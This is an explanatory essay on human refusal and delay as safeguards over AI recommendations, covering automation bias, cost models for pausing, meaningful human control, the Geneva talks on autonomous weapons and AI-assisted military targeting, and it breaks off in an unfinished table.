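# Human refusal and delay as a safeguard in AI-assisted decisions

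## What it means to decline or pause an automated recommendation

An automated recommendation is an action or judgement that a computer system proposes to a person, who may accept it or not. Examples include a score for signs of bleeding on a head scan, a ranking of job applicants, and a coding agent's request for permission to delete a folder. In many of these settings, a law, an employer or a designer gives a person the final decision, in the hope that somebody will notice when the system is wrong. *Refusal* is that person's decision not to do what the system recommends, whether by choosing something else or by not acting at all. A *pause* is a deliberate delay before acting on a recommendation, to look again, gather evidence or ask someone else.

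### Choosing differently, not acting, and waiting

If a hospital's software recommends a blood thinner for a patient, the doctor can instead prescribe another drug, prescribe nothing, or hold the order until scan results arrive. A log that records only whether the doctor immediately followed the recommendation would show the same entry for all three responses, even though they require different things of the doctor and go wrong in different ways.

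A doctor can decline a recommendation just by seeing that something is wrong with it, but choosing a different treatment requires knowing what to do instead. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, illustrate the difference with a route planner. If the planner shows a single route, the driver can only accept or reject it; if it shows several, the driver's choice becomes the output. They note that where the only alternative to accepting is correcting, the person has to be as capable as the machine at the task, whereas aborting requires only the ability to recognise an error. People who could not have done the machine's work can therefore still use a veto. However, a veto is safe only where leaving things as they are is safe. If a patient needs a blood thinner and the doctor rejects the recommended one without choosing another, the patient goes untreated.

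Every pause ends in acceptance or refusal, and its value depends on what the person does or learns in the meantime. A pause can also become a refusal without anyone deciding to refuse. If a recommended drug works only in the first few hours, for example, a doctor who waits until evening has in effect declined it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists other things an overseer can do, including flagging a case and escalating it to someone else. Flagging or escalating counts as a pause if the action waits for a reply, but is only a report if the action goes ahead anyway.

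Human refusal differs from algorithmic resignation, in which an organisation withholds a system's recommendations in some situations. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes this for situations such as those where the system is highly uncertain. Resignation may prevent some of the same errors as refusal, but the person never sees the advice and so has nothing to refuse.

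### What happens if the person does nothing

A system with a *human in the loop* acts only after a person approves, while a system with a *human on the loop* acts unless a person stops it. Writers use the phrases inconsistently, but readers can tell the arrangements apart by imagining that the operator has left the room, since only the second system would still act.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop's contribution to a gate, because it is a necessary link in the chain of causes that leads to an output. A person on the loop stands outside the chain, which runs to its end by default, but can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux draw the line between levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level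 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The scale presents this as one more increment, but Baum and Laux argue that it is a change of kind. They seem right, because an operator who doesn't respond to a proposal stops it at level 5 but lets the same proposal go ahead at level 6.

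The difference also affects pausing. A person in the loop, whose approval the system needs before it acts, can pause it simply by hesitating. For a person on the loop, who can only veto an action, hesitating uses up the time available for the veto. Anyone who wants to think must therefore stop the system first, which may require the very confidence they wanted time to gain. Inattention delays sound actions when the system needs approval, but lets unsound ones through when a person is only monitoring it.

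The same person may have to confirm some automated actions before they happen and override others to stop them. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can influence it only through settings chosen beforehand, such as the brake's sensitivity.

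Labels do not always follow these definitions. Chiodo and colleagues, for example, class a driver who can only accept or reject a single route as a human on the loop, but by Baum and Laux's definition, that driver is in the loop if the planner cannot proceed until the driver accepts.

Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop does not show how well they oversee the system. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without reading, is in the loop, but Baum and Laux deny that such a clerk oversees anything. A well-prepared monitor on the loop may protect people better. Neither arrangement is enough on its own for meaningful human control, which requires that people have real influence over what a system does and can fairly be held responsible for it.

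### The four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the person accepts or refuses it.

| | Person accepts | Person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is wrong** | Missed error | Catch |
| **Advice is right** | Sound acceptance | False refusal |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong or dangerous recommendations that a person refuses. A *false refusal* is the rejection of a correct recommendation, and the *false-refusal rate* is the share of correct recommendations that the person rejects. Researchers often call accepting incorrect advice *over-reliance* and rejecting correct advice *under-reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses these terms.

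Neither rate means much alone, since someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, warns that a test scoring only hits rewards suspicion. It borrows a remedy from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well a person tells two things apart from how ready the person is to raise an alarm. The measure of telling apart is

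d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the catch rate, F is the false-refusal rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Take two invented reviewers. One catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly refuses 20 per cent of sound advice, which gives a d′ of 1.68. The other catches 95 per cent and wrongly refuses 50 per cent, which gives 1.64. On catch rate alone the second reviewer looks far better. In fact the two are about equally good at telling wrong advice from right, and the second merely objects more readily.

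When errors are rare, it is harder to balance catching them against refusing sound recommendations. Suppose that 20 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and that a person catches half of them while refusing 5 per cent of the sound ones. That person correctly refuses 10 recommendations and wrongly refuses 49. Most of the refusals are mistakes, but they may still be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a false refusal.

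Published figures need some care because papers count differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is the acceptance of correct advice and a "false alarm" is the acceptance of wrong advice, so the catches are the wrong-advice cases that remain after subtracting the false alarms. The paper also counts only cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) similarly counts over-reliance only when the user first had the right answer and then gave it up for wrong advice, because a person who would have made the same mistake alone has not deferred to the machine.

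*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 assisted judgements, about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when shown wrong advice. In another 29, an expert corrected an earlier mistake when shown right advice. The 7 per cent is a share of all judgements, including those in which the advice was right, so subtracting it from 100 does not give the share of wrong advice that experts caught. Some of the reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency between the two readings, since no group repeated the task without the program.

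### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. It leads to commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both with 80 students in a simple flight simulator, in a study described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Some of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 among students who had no aid. On six others the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and they followed it 3.92 times on average, catching only about a third of the errors. They did not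 do so because they overestimated the aid's reliability, which they put at about 82 per cent when it was 94. Students with the aid still scored higher overall, at 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68 for the rest. Refusal can remedy only commission errors, because in an omission error there is no recommendation to refuse. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for judging clinical decision support, argues that clinicians read the absence of an alert as reassurance.

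Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one meets, even an irrelevant one. In the classic demonstration, reported in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people who had watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the share of United Nations members that were African, and those who had seen it stop at 65 gave 45 per cent. A person given a machine's advice may settle somewhere between it and their own answer rather than simply accept or refuse it. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts making their final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier figure and 0.44 to the program's; under a ten-second countdown the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. An expert whose own figure is a correct 20 per cent, and who sees the program propose 40, might split the difference at 30, which is on the wrong side of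 the 25 per cent line, without ever adopting the program's answer. Giving weight to advice is not irrational in itself, and the program improved the experts' accuracy overall, but they also moved towards its poor estimates, if less strongly. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, suggests that advice may influence people partly because they had not formed a view before they saw it. Designs known as cognitive forcing address this by making people think before they can accept advice, for example by recording their own answer first.

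### When a pause pays

A pause costs something every time and helps only when the advice is wrong. A simple test compares the two sides, taking as its baseline a person who would otherwise accept the recommendation. The pause pays if

p·c·L > D + (1−p)·f·B

On the left, p is the chance that the advice is wrong, c is the chance that the pause catches the error, and L is the loss avoided by catching it. Their product is the average gain from pausing. On the right, D is the harm from the delay, which occurs in every case, whether or not the advice is right. The remaining term is the average loss from wrongly refusing correct advice after a pause. In that term, (1−p) is the chance that the advice is right, f is the chance that the person then refuses it, and B is the benefit lost by refusing.

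As an invented example, let p = 0.02, L = 1,000, f = 0.05 and B = 40, in whatever unit suits the setting.

| Invented case | Average gain | Average cost | Does the pause pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5, D = 2 | 10 | 3.96 | Yes |
| c = 0.1, D = 2 | 2 | 3.96 | No |
| c = 0.5, D = 20 | 10 | 21.96 | No |

The machine is equally reliable in all three rows, and a missed error does the same harm. In the second row, the person rarely catches errors on a second look. In the third, the person catches them as often as in the first, but delay does more harm. Someone who rejected every recommendation would avoid an average loss of 20 (0.02 × 1,000) but forgo an average benefit of 39.2 (0.98 × 40), and so would do worse than someone who accepted everything. Under the first row's assumptions, pausing is better than either.

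Research on when a machine should hand a case to a person often uses similar tests. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) send a case to a reviewer when the chance of a machine error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes, a comparison they call standard. They apply this rule to a program that predicts whether a river will be dangerously warm for salmon, with illustrative costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the reviewer is perfect, a prediction of "safe" should be reviewed when the chance that it is wrong is above 1 per cent, and a prediction of "too warm" when that chance is above 33 per cent. The same chance of error can therefore justify pausing one recommendation but not another from the same machine. They also show that review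 raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on the cases sent for review, which in their data required the reviewer to be right about 93 per cent of the time.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for checking machine-read documents. It shows that if review costs too much relative to the loss from an error, or if the reviewer still errs too often, review is not worthwhile however low the machine's confidence.

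Doctors have long used a version of the test with three options: treat, do not treat, or test first. Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017), in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, apply it to tuberculosis in HIV-positive patients in Uganda. They put the chance of disease in these patients at about 17 per cent and take treatment to be worthwhile above 12 per cent, a threshold calculated for Rwanda. The laboratory test is weak at ruling out the disease, and they estimate that a negative result would bring the probability below 12 per cent only for patients who start below 28 per cent. The result can change the decision for a patient at 17 per cent, but waiting for it in order to decide on treatment would be pointless at 40 per cent, because treatment would be worthwhile either way. Likewise, if nothing a person could learn by pausing over a machine's advice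 would change their choice, c and f are both zero and only D remains.

Disputes over refusal as a safeguard are largely about c, D and f. Developers can often estimate p by testing the system, and L and B depend mostly on what is at stake, though people argue about those too. The other three depend on the person and the workplace, and they tend to change together. More time may raise c but also raises D, and greater suspicion raises both c and f. People who defend refusal expect c to be high enough to matter, while critics who call it false comfort think a tired or deferential reviewer brings c close to zero. Those who want fewer refusals point to f, and to D where delay is dangerous. If we start from the first row of the invented figures above and change one quantity at a time, pausing is no longer worthwhile once c falls below about 0.2, f rises above about 0.2, or D rises above about 8.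 A one-day delay to a loan decision may never bring D near that limit, but a delay in a stroke ward can push D past it in minutes.

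## The case for a human who can refuse

### Stanislav Petrov

People who defend human refusal often begin with Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow on 26 September 1983. His job was to register missile launches and report them to his superiors. In the early hours a siren sounded, and his screen showed a missile launch from the United States. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Four more launches appeared, and the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that no rule limited how long he could think, but that he knew every second of delay took valuable time away from the leadership.

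Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, although his instructions were to go by the computer and treat the operators as a support service. The alert also seemed too clear, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances. According to Physics Today, he expected a real American attack to come as a barrage rather than as five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was not certain at the time, and years later he put the odds at 50-50. He knew he had been right only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

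Petrov's doubts came from comparing the computer's verdict with a second sensor, how he expected an enemy to behave, and what he knew of the equipment. He also believed his civilian education mattered, because his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and at least three layers of command stood between his post and a decision to retaliate. The officers there had their own chances to recognise a false alarm, so the popular story that he prevented a nuclear war single-handed overstates his role. Soviet plans at the time called for waiting until warheads had exploded on Soviet soil, so a satellite alarm alone would probably not have set off a launch, although the BBC describes retaliation as almost certain. These facts also make his refusal less of a gamble than it sounds. If the attack had been real, the leadership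 would have lost some warning time, but ground radar would have picked up the missiles minutes later.

A single success at even odds is weak evidence of how often such refusals are right, and writers on the subject mention failures less often. On 7 December 1941 Kermit Tyler, an American lieutenant in Hawaii, told radar operators not to worry about a large group of aircraft on their screen because he thought they were American bombers due from California. They were Japanese planes on their way to Pearl Harbor. Tyler, like Petrov, used outside knowledge to dismiss a warning. Anyone who wants to rely on human refusal therefore has to explain what enables a person to refuse well.

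### Meaningful human control

The best-developed answer comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits the British organisation Article 36 with bringing the phrase "meaningful human control" to prominence. From 2013, Article 36 published papers arguing that international law should require such control over every individual attack.

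The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was meant to exclude token control. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued in 2016 that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Calvert (2025) summarises their requirements in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*: the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user must have accurate information about the technology, the intended outcome and the context. People must also be able to act and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable.

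Many governments quickly adopted the phrase. Abbink and colleagues suggest that it appealed to them partly because it left room for some autonomy in weapons, and partly because they could use it without first defining "autonomy". But this flexibility also meant that military lawyers, engineers and campaigners could all endorse the phrase while meaning different things by it, and Calvert cites several critics who found the concept too abstract to apply.

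In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for what they do if their decisions respond to reasons and are genuinely their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two requirements to machines and called the results *tracking* and *tracing*.

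A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with temperature but not with humidity. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger wants to get home in time for a football match. The car should respond to that wish, but also to the passenger's safety and the law, so it should not take sharp bends at high speed or ignore a stop sign, even if the passenger would. Its behaviour should change when a pedestrian steps into the road, but not when the score of the match changes.

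The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the car to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Kozlovski points out that a company does not satisfy this condition just by putting a safety driver in the front seat and declaring that person responsible. The driver also needs suitable training, and the car must make it physically possible to act on the responsibility. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018, people could point to the driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators who had allowed the car on the road, but it was hard to show that any of them had both the knowledge and the control that blame normally requires. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

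Neither condition includes a veto. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the surrounding people, rules and institutions as parts of the system. A car that brakes for pedestrians automatically may track the relevant reasons better than one that waits for its driver, and its behaviour can be traced back to a designer. On this theory, the power to refuse is one means of control among several, and is most useful where a machine is likely to miss a reason that a person nearby would notice.

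### Responsibility, authority and ability

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards.

- The designers state explicitly where the system may operate, including the moral limits on its use, and the system stays within those limits.
- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A driver who thinks the car is steering, in a car set up on the assumption that the driver is steering, lacks this.
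- The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to decisions by people who knew they were responsible, so that an investigator can work back from a harm to those decisions.

The third property bears most directly on refusal. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from earlier work on human-machine systems, and it amounts to an ordering:

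ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and they should have that authority only if they are able to use it. Ability includes skill, attention, time, information and tools. A driver may have full authority to take the wheel but almost no ability to use it if the car sounds its alarm a second before a collision. A manager who signs off an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates is in much the same position. In both cases the organisation can increase the person's ability, with earlier warnings or more time per case, or move the responsibility to whoever designed the arrangement. If it does neither, the person becomes what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call a scapegoat.

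Petrov's case is an awkward fit because his authority was less clear than his ability. He could doubt the alarm because he understood the equipment and could talk to the radar operators. The decision was his, but the protocol required him to base it on the computer's readouts, and the BBC calls what he did a breach of his instructions. By the ordering above, a designer who wanted more refusals like his would have had to write the radar operators' evidence into the protocol.

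### Four arguments for the power to refuse

People may know things that the system cannot take in. NarxCare, an American program, uses patients' histories of medication purchases to predict whether those who ask for opioids may be addicted. A history can include painkillers for a pet. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, use this case to show that a legitimate explanation may never reach the system, whereas a doctor can ask the patient for it. This is the most practical of the arguments, and it is sound, but it depends on the doctor knowing when to ask. Radiologists learn to notice when a patient breathes during a scan, and they pause the scan because they know the image will be bad. Buijsman and colleagues observe that most AI systems show no comparable sign of trouble and can give wrong answers with high confidence. They propose adding such signs, for example a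 warning when a case is unlike the data used to train the system. Designers could also add veterinary prescriptions to NarxCare's data, but that would leave other gaps that nobody has thought of yet. Outside knowledge can also mislead people, as it misled Tyler.

Another argument for human reviewers is that a faulty program makes the same mistake wherever it runs, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients. Suppose that ten hospitals use one program and it makes the same error in each. If each hospital's reviewer has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Even mediocre reviewers would then be valuable as a group. But this result depends heavily on the reviewers' chances being independent. If the error is hard to see for the same reason everywhere, or if the program's answer has swayed all ten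 reviewers, they may do little better than one. A reviewer who notices the error also protects the other nine hospitals only if they report it and somebody acts on the report. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, mentions a computer error in 1979 that showed 2,200 incoming missiles at several American headquarters at once. Checks against radar and satellites exposed the error. The people in those headquarters were useful because they had sources of information that did not share the fault.

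When an act is irreversible, a pause can be worthwhile even if reviewers catch few errors. A bank can reopen a loan application that it wrongly refused, but nobody can undo a missile strike. In the test for pauses set out earlier, irreversibility makes L, the loss avoided by catching an error, very large. With the invented figures used there, a pause that catches only one error in ten becomes worthwhile once L passes 1,980. But inaction can be irreversible too. Petrov said he knew that nobody would be able to correct his mistake if he made one, and that was true whichever way he decided. The argument therefore supports a pause only where waiting keeps both options open, as it usually does before someone deletes a database.

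The fourth argument is that someone must be answerable for what happens. Kozlovski says this can mean that someone deserves the blame, that someone can explain the decision, or that the decision expresses someone's values. In his fictional example, a personnel executive named Herbert rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited program advised it. Neither Herbert nor anyone around him knows that the program is biased against Black women. Herbert had the final say, but he is not answerable in any of the three senses, because he could not have known that he was discriminating, cannot explain why the program ranked April as it did, and does not share its bias. A right to refuse therefore makes someone answerable only if that person can find out enough to use it. Otherwise, the designers or the managers who bought the program are better candidates.

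Some people hold a stronger version of this view, which does not depend on how many errors a human catches. Calvert reports that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who write on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, want a human to act as a fail-safe and to attract accountability, but also to exercise moral agency. On that view, a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it would make fewer mistakes, because the victim is owed a decision by someone who can grasp what it means. Evidence about how many errors humans catch can neither refute nor support this view, and people who judge an arrangement by its results may draw the opposite conclusion. Abbink and colleagues note that if machines protect people's interests better than human operators do, there may even be a duty to replace the operators. Their example is the self-driving car, which removes the risk of drunk driving.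 Much of the disagreement about refusal depends on whether the decision in question is more like killing someone or more like steering a car.

### Keeping the skill to refuse

Buijsman and colleagues add that people need their own skills and values to refuse advice competently, and that both may weaken over time if the machine does most of the judging. On skill, they cite research in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to do tasks unaided, as they relied more on AI. In another study, auditors who had mainly worked with support software did worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. Doctors have also reported less confidence in their own diagnoses after relying on such systems. Doctors who lose that confidence are less likely to overrule the machine, even when they are right.

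Values are harder to observe. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues describe, people used a writing assistant that researchers had biased to one side to write about whether social media is good for society. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent noticed it when it contradicted their view. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased system kept making the same kind of error after researchers took the system away. If a machine can shift the standards people use to judge its advice, they may no longer see a reason to refuse it.

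The evidence for lasting change is thin. Some of it is self-report, and the image study tested people on only one unaided task afterwards. Buijsman and colleagues present the gradual shift in values as a hypothesis, and they accept that some losses of skill do not matter, such as the ability to write code unaided if a programmer does better with help. They think people do badly when their main job is to correct a machine, and they prefer arrangements in which people do complete tasks of their own, which is not quite a defence of the veto. In one trial of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI system each read the scans independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. The radiologist kept practising the whole skill, and the screening found more cancers with less work. On this account, people keep the ability to refuse by regularly making independent judgements, which someone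 who only has a right of refusal may hardly ever do.

### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski's main objection to the theory of meaningful human control is that it assumes the relevant reasons determine the right choice, when often they do not. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal, because then a slightly higher salary in one would settle the matter. Kozlovski calls such cases *reasons underdetermination* and thinks they are common. If a program recommends giving an organ to patient A, and there are strong and very different reasons in favour of patient B, a doctor told to ensure that the system "tracks reasons" has no way to tell whether to refuse.

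Supporters of the theory have proposed ways to rank competing reasons. In one thought experiment, a driver takes manual control of her self-driving car, and the car takes it back when she fails to slow for an obstruction, because her wish to drive ranks below safety. Kozlovski accepts that a ranking can handle this case, but doubts that it can handle one like a commander deciding how to punish soldiers who mutinied over unpaid wages, where justice, deterrence and reconciliation conflict and there is no common unit for weighing them. A program could assign a number to each, but the precision would be invented. Explaining the program's decision would not help much either. A doctor who learns that it ranked patient A above patient B because of age still does not know why age outweighed everything in B's favour, and may be too perplexed to object.

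The objection shows that tracking alone cannot tell people when to refuse. It also limits the earlier table of four outcomes, because a refusal in such a case is neither a catch nor a false refusal. The objection is much weaker against refusal where advice can be plainly wrong, as in 1983, when missiles either were in the air or were not. A person can also recognise a bad reason without knowing the best option. Kozlovski concedes that for assigning blame it may be enough to check that a decision did not rest on clearly wrong grounds, such as April's race. Where several options are acceptable, the case for a human has to rest on something other than error. One possible reason, which Kozlovski takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is that people can commit themselves to an option and so make it their own. That would be a reason for the doctor to choose between A and B herself, rather than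 wait for a recommendation and then decide whether to veto it.

### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have debated for more than a decade how much human control over weapons the law should require. The United States has avoided the word "control". A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, so a missile-defence system with seconds to respond need not meet the same standard as a planned strike. The judgement may also come well before the attack, when a commander decides where and when to switch the weapon on. Article 36's proposal, by contrast, would require somebody to have control over each attack. A weapon that picks its own targets inside an area a commander approved that morning might satisfy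 the directive while leaving nobody able to refuse a particular strike.

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. The number of countries that support negotiating on the basis of the resulting draft grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts adopted their final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations but says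 it understates the progress made.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed negotiations on rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability, but the proposal failed. On 21 November 2026 the member countries agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Most countries favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

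## The case for delay in military targeting

The Geneva talks concern weapons that attack without a person's approval, but AI also plays a large part in attacks that people approve. Decision-support systems sort through drone footage, satellite images and intelligence reports, propose targets, and leave the decision to a commander. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) thinks these systems affect human judgement more than people assume, partly by changing how much time there is for it. Dorsey writes that people tend to regard the systems as fairly harmless because a human can correct their errors. Some lawyers and humanitarian workers argue that slowness itself protects civilians. On that view, a faster process gives less protection even if somebody can still refuse at the end.

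### Tactical patience

*Tactical patience* means slowing down before using force, to reduce the risk to civilians. Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), wrote in 2023 that extra time lets a military see more, understand more and develop more options.

To see more, an observer often has to build a *pattern of life*, a picture of who is present in an area and when they come and go. Nobody can speed this up, because the observer has to wait while people go about their day. Old footage is a poor substitute if conditions have changed. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. The head of US Central Command, which ran the operation, said his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to develop a pattern of life. Stewart and Hinds add that earlier video would not have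 helped, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people behaved.

Understanding also takes time, because officers who plan an operation themselves learn about the enemy, the civilians and the terrain as they compare courses of action. If they get a finished plan from a program, they may know what it contains but not what it leaves out. Stewart and Hinds quote Dwight Eisenhower as saying that plans are useless but planning is indispensable.

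With more time, a commander can also bring up other units, warn residents or decide not to attack, and civilians can take shelter or leave. These gains do not depend on anyone finding an error, so the test for pauses set out earlier leaves them out. If W is the average harm to civilians that waiting avoids without any refusal, a pause pays if

p·c·L + W > D + (1−p)·f·B

As before, p·c·L is the average gain from catching wrong recommendations, D is the harm from delay, and the last term is the average loss from wrongly refusing sound ones. W may be large in a town whose residents are leaving, but it is negative if people are gathering near the target.

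### Where the time disappears

Many armed forces choose targets through a procedure called the *joint targeting cycle*. Dorsey outlines six phases: commanders set objectives; staff identify, verify and rank targets; they compare ways of striking each target; they assign forces; the forces attack; and staff assess the results. AI systems are used mainly in identifying and ranking targets, in comparing ways to strike them, and in the attack itself. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American officials described one such system as helping to identify priority targets and choose the weapons. Much of the reduction in time therefore comes before the final approval, in work where analysts used to compare photographs and reports with one another.

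Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports about Israel's war in Gaza that AI decision-support systems now help identify, select and nominate targets. They warn that this can limit people's role in legally significant decisions or even exclude them, and that speed, cognitive bias and system error can all distort oversight. Stewart and Hinds describe how a small error can grow at each step when one algorithm's output feeds another, leaving the person at the end with almost no way to trace it.

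Commanders need time to think if they are to follow the law of war. They must take all feasible precautions to verify a target, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so the commander has to make the kind of judgement that Kozlovski thinks reasons alone may not settle. Dorsey worries that armed forces increasingly replace this judgement with numbers, such as casualty estimates and the *non-combatant casualty cutoff value*, a preset threshold for expected civilian deaths. This trend is older than AI, but Dorsey expects the speed and scale of AI systems to strengthen it. That could happen because a commander with many strikes to approve can compare a number with a threshold much faster than they can decide whether the harm is excessive.

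### The case for speed

Supporters of these systems reply that speed can also protect civilians. Some targeting work is routine, such as moving data between programs, and a force that automates it could spend more time on the final judgement. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, cuts hours or days of work to minutes by letting staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program. The ICRC accepts that collecting information faster and more widely could help commanders reduce the risk to civilians. Stewart and Hinds mention tools that might alert forces to civilians nearby or recognise the emblems of protected sites.

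Delay can also lead to deaths. A mobile rocket launcher may fire while analysts wait for a clearer picture. American forces in Kabul feared another bombing three days after a suicide attack at the airport. If the car they hit had carried explosives, waiting might have killed many people.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes a similar dilemma in Syria in 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that gave the Maven Smart System its name, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A vehicle near a raid may carry fighters, so a commander who waits to find out puts soldiers at risk. According to the survivor of the attack, the three men in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home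 from an olive press. Two of them died and the survivor lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. Faster detection shortened the time for the decision, but it also created the decision, because without the software the commander might never have known of the vehicle.

Fast decisions also go wrong in air defence. In 2003 American Patriot batteries twice fired at friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles. Investigators found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. A Patriot crew has no time to study a target's pattern of life, so any remedy has to come earlier, in training or in the settings that control when the system may fire.

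Stewart and Hinds doubt that automation leaves more time for tactical patience. They argue that people see, understand and find options throughout the process, not only when someone decides whether to "pull the trigger". An analyst who compares photographs of a compound may notice a new gate that a commander who receives only the finished file will miss, however long they spend on it. The argument is convincing for identifying and verifying targets, but less so for clerical steps, which involve little judgement and where the time saved is a plain gain.

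Armed forces also have to choose what to do with the time they save. Suppose a team works ten hours a day, and each target takes 60 minutes to prepare and 15 to review. If software cuts preparation to 5 minutes, the team has several options.

| Invented case | Preparation per target | Review per target | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 |
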